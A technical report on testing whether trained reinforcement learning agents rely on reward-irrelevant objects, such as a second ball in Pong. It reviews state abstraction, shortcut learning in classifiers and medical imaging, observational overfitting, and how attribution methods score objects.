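# Testing Whether Trained Agents Ignore Objects That Do Not Affect Their Reward

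## What it means for an agent to ignore an object

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its designers do not tell it which parts of its surroundings matter. The agent receives an image or a set of measurements, acts, and then receives a number, the reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before high rewards. An agent can therefore score well even if its choices depend on things in view that have no bearing on the task. Testing for this requires exact definitions of "depend" and "no bearing".

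### A game of Pong with a spare ball

In the video game Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version with a second ball that bounces off the same walls and paddles but does not affect the score.

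The state of this game is everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next: the positions of both balls and both paddles, and the directions in which the balls are moving. The agent's actions are moving its paddle up, moving it down, and leaving it still. After each step, the agent receives a reward of +1 if ball 1 gets past the opponent, −1 if the agent misses ball 1, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay.

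A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In most current agents it is a neural network. A value function predicts return: $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets these notions in their usual frame, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, a reward function $R$ and a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state. The best achievable values, $Q^*$, satisfy

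$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads, assuming perfect play afterwards.

The agent receives images rather than the state itself. In the two-ball game, it gets four successive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling. The definitions below are about states, so they apply to a test on images only to the extent that the images reveal the state.

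### Irrelevant objects and policies that ignore them

Split the state into the object in question, $o$, and the rest, $x$. For ball 2, $o$ is its position and direction, and $x$ holds ball 1 and the two paddles. The object is reward-irrelevant if

$$Q^*(x,o,a) = Q^*(x,o',a) \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ every action } a \text{ and all } o, o'.$$

The policy ignores the object if

$$\pi(a|x,o) = \pi(a|x,o') \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ every action } a \text{ and all } o, o'.$$

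Whether the equation for $Q^*$ holds depends only on the game, while the equation for $\pi$ describes one trained agent. Testers look for a fault in which an object satisfies the $Q^*$ equation but the agent's policy violates the $\pi$ equation for that object. Ignoring an object is not good in itself, since an agent that ignored ball 1 would satisfy the $\pi$ equation for that ball and lose the game.

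Beylier and colleagues programmed the game so that ball 2 meets the definition of irrelevance. The opponent follows ball 1, and only a point scored with ball 1 ends the rally and resets both balls. As long as the balls do not collide, ball 2 cannot change how much reward the agent can still earn. The trained agents still went for ball 2 some of the time.

The words "all $o, o'$" matter because a policy can rely on an irrelevant object and still play correctly. Both balls start mid-screen, moving in the same horizontal direction and in opposite vertical directions, so each mirrors the other until they reach a paddle. A policy could therefore infer ball 1's height from ball 2 and play the opening of every rally correctly. It would be relying on ball 2 even though ball 2 is irrelevant, since $x$ already contains ball 1. To detect this, a tester has to move ball 2 while holding ball 1 still,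 because ordinary play seldom includes that comparison.

Exact equality is also a strict standard outside toy games. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact schemes cannot merge any situations when no two are identical, and they study approximate schemes. In practice, a tester sets a tolerance and checks whether moving the object changes $Q^*$, or the policy's output, by more than that.

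### Leaving an object out of the reward formula

These definitions belong to an older theory of state abstraction, which studies when a learner can merge several states and treat them as one. Dropping ball 2 merges all states that differ only in ball 2. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted such mergers by what they preserve. The same three researchers restate the scheme and its guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, for planning with known rules and for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates $Q^*$ from experience. From strictest to loosest:

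| Merged states must share | Planning on merged states | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (the model) | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Optimal action values, $Q^*$ | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Optimal policy, though the values may not settle |
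| The best action only | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

This report uses the definition of irrelevance in the $Q^*$ row. The loosest row comes from *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), which counts a variable as "policy irrelevant" in a state if some single action is optimal whatever value the variable takes. In the paper's main example, a simulated taxi must fetch a passenger and deliver them, losing one point per step. Until the pickup, the passenger's destination does not affect where the taxi should drive, but it does affect the return, since a longer trip loses more points. The destination is therefore policy irrelevant before the pickup but fails the $Q^*$ test.

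Their smaller example shows why the loosest row gives no guarantee. One action earns a point immediately and leads to a state where at most one more point is available. The other earns nothing immediately but leads to a state worth three points. The two states differ only in a variable that an optimal policy can ignore. However, a learner that merges them treats both actions as leading to the same state, so it chooses the one that earns the immediate point and ends up with a lower total. An agent can therefore need a variable to learn an optimal policy even if it doesn't need that variable to follow the policy afterwards.

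As the top row of the table shows, an object can be relevant even if it does not appear in the reward formula. Merging states in a way that preserves the model is called *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) requires that, for every action, merged states give the same immediate reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Leaving an object out of the reward formula satisfies only the condition on rewards. In Pong, the reward depends on where the ball goes and the formula does not include the opponent's paddle, but the paddle determines whether a shot comes back. Ball 2 would also become relevant if the programmers had made the opponent follow it, because its position would help predict which shots the opponent will miss, even with the same reward formula. Establishing that an object is irrelevant therefore requires examining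 the rules of the environment as well as the scoring.

If an object satisfies the model condition and the policy ignores it, then the rewards, the actions and everything else in the game are independent of the object, and so is the return. For an object that satisfies the condition, any real change in return when it moves therefore proves that the policy relies on it. Equality of $Q^*$ alone is not enough to draw this conclusion about an imperfect agent. For example, one setting of a switch might give a point immediately, while the other lights a button that gives a point when pressed on the next step. Without discounting, the best achievable return is the same for both settings, but an agent that never presses buttons gets a lower return with the second, even if its policy ignores the switch.

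### Four claims about a network and an object

"The agent pays attention to ball 2" can mean at least four things: that the network encodes ball 2, that its scores for the actions depend on ball 2, that the action the agent chooses does, or that the agent's return does. People often wrongly treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the next.

Encoding means that someone could recover the object's position from the activity of the network's hidden units. Suppose one unit rises and falls with the height of ball 2, while every weight leading out of it is zero. The position is there to be read, and the scores are the same wherever ball 2 goes. Real networks are seldom so tidy, but the gap is real enough for Beylier and colleagues, who measure attention at the last hidden layer, to warn that attention profiles alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature. In Breakout, a game of knocking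 out bricks with a ball, two of their four training algorithms produced agents that gave the bricks about 20% of their measured attention, and recolouring the bricks left the return of those agents roughly where it was. (Recolouring tests reliance on colour. The agents may still have used the bricks' positions.)

An agent's ratings of its actions can change while the action it takes stays the same. Suppose a network rates up at 0.70, stay at 0.50 and down at 0.20, and moving ball 2 changes the ratings to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20. An agent that always takes the top-rated action goes up in both cases, so its policy ignores this change by the definition above. If the agent instead picks at random, with the ratings as weights, the same change alters its behaviour. A test report therefore has to state how the agent chooses an action from its ratings. A change in estimated values can also be correct.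 In the taxi problem, the destination affects the correct values before the pickup, even though it doesn't affect the correct action.

An agent's actions can depend on an irrelevant object without lowering its return. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that wins points with a shot the opponent cannot reach, and notes that neither paddle can alter the outcome once the shot is on its way. If the agent's paddle followed the irrelevant ball 2 during those frames, its score would not suffer. An optimal policy could even rely on ball 2 in every rally, if it used ball 2 only to choose between equally good moves.

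Such reliance on ball 2 is harmless as long as the agent plays the same game. If the rules change, or if ball 2 behaves in ways it never did in training, the reliance could lower the agent's reward.

### A relevant object used for the wrong reason

The opponent's paddle is a different case from ball 2, though people often confuse the two. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes Pong agents whose decisions pass through readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects. One agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely without regard to the ball. The cause was the game's code, which makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights correlate at above 99%. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the steadier signal. Making the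 opponent invisible reduced the agents to the level of random play.

The opponent's paddle is relevant by the definition above, because its position affects which shots will win. A good policy may respond to it, so checking whether the policy ignores it would be the wrong test. The agent's mistake was in how it used the paddle's position. If the ball's path is held fixed, moving the opponent can be a reason to aim the return differently, but it does not change where the ball will arrive. A policy that misses the ball because its paddle follows the opponent's picks an action whose $Q^*$ is below the best available. For a relevant object, the tester therefore compares the policy's response with the response that $Q^*$ warrants. Delfosse and colleagues also showed that a relevant object is not always necessary. Agents trained with the opponent removed from their input could still play, by hitting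 steep shots that are hard to catch.

In an earlier study, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents often won with the full 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations against an opponent that always followed the ball. Against an opponent that moved with the ball only when the ball was approaching, the baseline agent could not get above 15 points in 10,000 iterations. The study suggests that the agents were using the first opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the second opponent were simply harder to beat.

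Near-copies like this also complicate the definition of irrelevance. Jong and Stone remark that if you duplicate a variable that always matters, each copy becomes policy irrelevant given the other, but the two together are still relevant. Finding that each of several objects is irrelevant on its own therefore doesn't show that they are irrelevant together.

### Why a high training return settles none of this

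Training return is an average over the situations that occurred in training, so it can fail to distinguish a policy that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent's paddle. If the ball and paddle are nearly always at the same height, the two policies nearly always move alike and earn nearly the same return. States where the policies would move differently are rare or absent, so they contribute almost nothing to the average. Running more episodes of the same game makes the average more precise but doesn't add the missing states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) criticize the field's standard practice of training and evaluating agents in identical environments, because it masks shortcuts, which are rules that succeed only while a feature happens to go with the right answer.

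Return is a poor guide even to what an agent has encoded. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduced five agents that learn partly from a built-in simulator of the game, which is itself learned from experience. All five matched their published scores. But when the simulators were run separately, with another program choosing the actions, they made errors in whether the ball was visible and how it moved. The scores did not reveal these errors, though the study trained each agent only once, and a policy can represent the ball well where its simulator does not.

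Researchers need other kinds of evidence, and each bears on different claims. They can examine hidden units to learn what a network encodes. Attribution methods score each part of the input for its contribution to one output, so they concern the network's scores for its actions. The results are often drawn as a heat map called a saliency map. These methods can mislead, so researchers check them on models trained with a planted cue, a feature deliberately tied to the right answer. A perturbation test changes one object in the environment, holds the rest fixed and measures the agent's actions or return. A few dozen episodes can fail to reveal a real effect, so a claim of ignoring also needs an equivalence test, a statistical test that can support the claim that an effect is smaller than a chosen margin. For some networks, a mathematical proof can cover every position of the object within a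 stated range, including untested positions.

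## Shortcut learning in classifiers, and how agents acquire the same fault

Most of the theory of shortcuts comes from classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. A classifier takes no actions, so a researcher can edit the photograph, run the network again and see at once whether the label changes. An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and failed when he could not see a face.

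### Why training can settle on a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance.

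At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. Which rule it learns depends on its architecture, the data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the method used to reduce that error. This network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel, which makes location easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. They add that with the usual loss function for classifiers, a network tends to stop learning once it has learned a simple feature that works.

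A small calculation shows how a model can come to rely on the easier cue. *CIVIL* (2025), a study of robots that learn by copying people, gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Let $c$ and $b$ be the positions of the cup and the bowl, each measured from its usual place, so that $b = c$ throughout training. The robot should move its hand to $c$, and it computes the hand position as $w_c c + w_b b$. Every pair of weights with $w_c + w_b = 1$ fits the training data perfectly, including $w_c = 0$ and $w_b = 1$, which uses only the bowl.

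Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from zero, it ends at the solution with the smallest weights, here one half each. If the bowl is more conspicuous, so that its position reaches the network as $3b$ instead of $b$, the condition becomes $w_c + 3w_b = 1$, and gradient descent ends at $w_c = 0.1$ and $w_b = 0.3$. The hand position is then $0.1c + 0.9b$, so if someone moves the cup 10 cm and leaves the bowl in place, the hand moves 1 cm.

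### Identical training, different shortcuts

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

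The same team found that seeds also affect which shortcut a network uses. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, they checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They compared the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although all did the main task about equally well.

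These results qualify a claim by Geirhos and colleagues that deep networks always learn the easiest solution. Which solution is easiest seems to depend partly on chance in the training run. A test result for one trained agent may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the most accurate model has to use the unwanted cue. An example of the latter is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information not otherwise in the photograph, in which case ignoring them would have lowered accuracy on the training distribution.

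A reward-irrelevant object cannot create this conflict for an agent that sees the full state, because the agent can earn the highest possible return without using the object. But if the images hide part of the state, an object that is correlated with the hidden part carries useful information, and the best policy available to the agent may have to use it.

### A horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag

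PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to examine a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and feeds the summaries to a linear model. Average precision for horses, which is higher when a classifier ranks true horse pictures above the rest, was nearly the same for the two, at 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

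The suspicion came from heat maps that the researchers made with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the pixels. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The tag appeared in both the training and test pictures, so relying on it did not lower the test score.

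Editing the pictures confirmed the suspicion. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The researchers suggest that the deep network avoided this fault because it had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes similar animals.

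Thousands of heat maps are too many to inspect by eye, so the same study introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar ones. It shrinks every map to a small grid, links each map to the ones most like it, and builds a matrix from the links. The eigenvalues of this matrix, numbers that summarise its structure, indicate how many well-separated groups there are. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in portrait pictures, and the tag in landscape pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups.

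SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square by repeating the border pixels, and the network was using the plain blue padding around many aeroplane pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the heat maps by hand. SpRAy suits cues that stay in one place, like a tag or a border. A ball that moves around the screen would spread its attribution over many locations, which may make it harder to pick out as a group.

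### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested pneumonia classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

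That drop raised the suspicion, and the pneumonia rates at the two sites suggested a cause. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Its higher score on the pooled data came partly from comparisons between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other.

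A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. According to the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), the metal markers showing the patient's left or right side often differed between hospitals, which made the hospital trivial to identify. The network's accuracy showed that the images contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used it.

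Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence by varying the training data. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new data from the training hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The researchers caution that they could not identify every factor behind the differences between the hospitals.

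Models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays showed a more extreme version of the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, observed that many published models had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers rebuilt such a model using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

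DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations before blaming shortcuts. Simpler networks transferred no better. Counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either. Saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows and image edges. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of the disease shifted accordingly. Swapping random patches of the same size produced a significantly smaller shift, so the model was responding to the markers rather than to the editing.

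They also showed that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. A model that used either as a cue for COVID-19 could keep its score at a new hospital if the same correlation held there.

Some later work looks for cues in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that can detect only one kind of cue could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast alone were enough in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists. Neither worked in three datasets curated by medical professionals, one of them from the Spanish source that DeGrave and colleagues used for positive images. This rules out only sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in those three datasets, and DeGrave and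 colleagues had found that models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on images from other sources.

### Shortcuts without labels

In these cases, a cue happened to occur with the correct label. Unsupervised models learn from data without labels, so it is less obvious how they could acquire the fault. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag unusual ones. These models often flagged the right examples because of the wrong features. The paper attributed this mostly to the models' structure rather than the data, because the structure prevented them from detecting the features that mattered, even with vast amounts of data. Combining several kinds of model helped, because their weaknesses partly cancelled out.

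*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extended the finding to unsupervised learning more broadly and called the effect widespread. The reason to suspect it was the long record of such effects in supervised models, and the evidence came from attribution methods that build on layer-wise relevance propagation. Attribution shows where a model's output comes from, which is weaker confirmation than editing the horse pictures or swapping the X-ray markers. Developers build many other systems on top of unsupervised models, so an agent that receives its images through such a model could inherit the model's shortcuts before it receives any reward.

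### How agents overfit to what is on the screen

A classifier gets the same training photographs whatever labels it assigns, but an agent's actions determine what it sees next. As its policy converges, the agent sees less and less of the environment. A game agent that always takes the same route through a level never encounters the situations that would show whether it is relying on the obstacles or on the scenery.

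Clocks and score counters give an agent another cue. If a pit always comes up after 40 seconds of play, jumping when the clock reads 40 earns as much as jumping at the pit. The digits stay in the same corner of the screen, which may make them easier to learn than the shape of a pit. The two rules lead to different actions only on a level where the pit comes sooner or later.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this fault its name and a mathematical form. An agent overfits observationally when it depends on properties of its observations that have no bearing on the underlying game. To produce the fault on purpose, the study keeps the game fixed and changes how it looks. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that each version combines useful features with decorative ones that differ between versions. In symbols,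 the agent observes

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the true state, $f$ extracts the useful features, $g_\theta$ produces the decoration for version $\theta$, and $h$ combines them. The agent trains on some versions. The generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on those and its expected performance across all versions. Because the game never changes, a gap cannot come from new rules or harder levels.

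The experiments used neural networks in standard simulated control tasks, and also the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem simple enough for exact analysis. For a one-step version of the regulator, the study proved that an agent with random (Gaussian) starting weights, trained by gradient descent, must have a generalisation gap. Intuitively, as with the cup and bowl, if the decoration also reveals the state, training leaves some weight on it, and that weight causes errors when the decoration changes. The proof covers only this simple case, so experiments are needed to find out whether a deep network has the fault, and how badly.

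### Imitation and causal confusion

Some agents learn by copying an expert's recorded actions instead of by earning reward. The recordings show what the expert saw and did, but not which of the things in view caused each action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) found that these agents can pick the wrong causes.

Imitators are especially likely to rely on the expert's previous action as a cue. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 20 frames. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the recording in 19 frames out of 20. When the policy drives, however, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among imitators that see a history of observations. Even without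 a record of past actions, a policy can infer them from changes in the car's speed across successive frames.

An agent trained by reward is less prone to this fault, because it faces the consequences of its mistakes during training. A car that never brakes soon crashes and receives little reward. But the agent can still learn to rely on a cue that works throughout training, such as the clock in a level that never changes.

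The 2019 study added a misleading cue to the observations in simplified environments to study the problem under controlled conditions. Its remedy separates the observation into distinct variables, then trains one policy that can work with any selection of those variables as the supposed causes. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ selections, which is more than a thousand for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty. To find the right one, the method tries selections in the environment or asks the expert. The study also found evidence of the fault in natural settings, but tested the remedy only in the simpler synthetic ones.

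Agents can also learn from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Researchers first fit a model of the reward to these judgements, and the agent then learns from that model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which the reward model learned the wrong causes, even from large numbers of judgements. When this happens, an object that is irrelevant to what people want could still affect the agent's reward.

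### How common the fault is, and what reduces it

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey they later retitled *The Clever Hans Mirage*, treat sensitivity to backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as a known property of machine learning systems. Researchers have found related failures in game agents that run past the coin they seemed to be seeking, in robot policies, and in language-model agents' choice of tools. These cases don't show how common such failures are, because researchers tend to publish the failures they find. D'Amour and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. They applied one procedure to image classification, medical imaging, language and health records, and found underspecification in all four. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year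 into the pandemic found so few clinically viable medical imaging models.

Training on data that breaks the correlation can help, as it did in the hospital experiment when pneumonia was equally common at both sites. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help, since it contains the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues report that robotics researchers have had success with a similar approach, which randomly varies a simulator's colours, textures and lighting during training. This works for the features that the researchers thought to vary.

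Other remedies for imitation try to stop the policy from using the wrong cue:

- *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to work out which observations to hide. In two small control tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm, its policy came close to one from which the researchers had removed the misleading cues by hand.
- OREO, a method described in *GABRIL* (2025), divides the image into objects and hides some at random during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them.
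- *GABRIL* itself uses recordings of where people look to discourage the policy from using other parts of the image. Adding it to OREO improved the results.

Varying the starting state and recording people's gaze both add information that the original recordings lack, while OREO uses only the recorded images. When a cue matches the right answer perfectly, it is impossible to tell from the recordings alone whether the expert was using the cue. DeGrave and colleagues point out that one popular family of remedies trains a model to ignore an image's source. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model that ignores the source must also ignore the diagnosis.

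*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares such methods when data is scarce and the misleading correlation is strong. Whether they work under those conditions matters most in safety-critical fields. Removing a cue can also lead a model to rely on a substitute. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the model could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

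## How attribution methods score an object

Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to find the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Attribution methods compute the scores behind such maps in different ways, and an object that gets zero from one method can get a large score from another.

### Three networks that agree on one frame

Take a frame of Pong in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are both two units above the middle of the screen. Let $b$ be the ball's height and $e$ the opponent's, so $b = e = 2$, and let $f$ be a network's score for moving the agent's paddle up. Consider three networks:

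$$f = b, \qquad f = 0.5b + 0.5e, \qquad f = \max(b, e).$$

All three networks give a score of 2 for this frame, and they nearly agree throughout ordinary play because the opponent follows the ball. But moving the opponent up to 4 without moving the ball leaves the score at 2 in the first network and raises it to 3 in the second and 4 in the third. Only the first network ignores the opponent, so a method suited to this test should give $e$ a score of zero in that network and a non-zero score in the other two.

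Many methods compare the frame with a baseline, an input meant to contain no information. Here the baseline is a height of 0 for both objects, for which all three networks output 0. We assume that hiding an object has the same effect as setting its height to 0. With real images, the effect of hiding an object depends on what the tester puts in its place.

### Gradients and relevance

The simplest score is the input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly. Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, compute it for a network that estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$. Their pixel saliency map for a frame $s_0$ has one entry per pixel:

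$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}.$$

For the opponent's height $e$, the gradient is 0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. In the third, it is undefined at $b = e$, because a small increase in $e$ raises $f$ but a small decrease leaves $f$ unchanged. If the ball is even slightly higher than the opponent, the gradient for $e$ is 0.

With images, a gradient gives the effect of brightening a pixel. Moving an object such as the ball is a different change, because the pixels it leaves go dark and the pixels it enters light up. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* raises the related objection that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to make it look unlike a real frame.

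Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores of all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is 2 in the example. For the first network, the ball gets the whole 2, and for the second, each object gets 1. For the third, the two objects are level at every point on the line, so the gradient is undefined throughout. If the ball is slightly higher in the actual frame, it is also higher at every point after the baseline. The ball then gets the entire score and the opponent gets 0, although moving the opponent up would change the network's output.

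Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heat maps, divides up the output score one layer at a time. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2015, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The opponent gets 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. In the third, the answer depends on the wiring. One network might compute the maximum as $e + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - e)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. When the objects are level, the ReLU part contributes nothing, so the opponent gets 2 and the ball gets 0. Another network might compute $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(e - b)$, which has the same output for every possible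 input. There the ball gets 2 and the opponent gets 0.

### Hiding one part of the frame

Occlusion methods run the network a second time with part of the frame hidden. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* does this by blurring. Given a frame $I$ and a pixel $(i,j)$, it mixes the frame with a blurred copy $A(I)$:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M.$$

The mask $M$ is a soft spot centred on the pixel, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Near the centre the result is mostly blurred, and far away it is the original frame. The scores for the policy and the value function are

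$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. The raw scores gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. To save time, the method blurs at every fifth pixel in each direction. For a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, that means 256 blurred copies, and the resulting grid of scores is then enlarged to fit the frame.

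If blurring the opponent hides it, the opponent's score $S_\pi$ is 0 in the first network. In the second, $f$ falls from 2 to 1, so the score is $\tfrac12 \times 1^2 = 0.5$. In the third, $f$ stays at 2 and the score is 0. Squaring removes the sign, so the map cannot show whether an object raised or lowered an action's score. Squaring also makes weak effects look weaker, since halving the change in $f$ quarters the score.

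Iyer and colleagues hide whole objects instead. Their program slides a small picture of each kind of object across the frame to find matches, a technique called template matching. It then paints over one object with the background colour, which gives a new frame $s_o$, and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a).$$

A positive $w$ means the object's presence raises the action's estimated return, as a pellet might in Pac-Man, and a negative $w$ means its presence lowers that estimate, as a ghost might. According to the paper, scoring $k$ objects takes $2k$ runs of the network. All the objects can share one run on the original frame, so $k+1$ runs are enough.

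The opponent's $w$ is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. In the third, hiding the opponent leaves $f = \max(2, 0) = 2$, so $w = 0$, and hiding the ball also gives $w = 0$. The object saliency map for this network is therefore blank, even though the two objects together completely determine the score.

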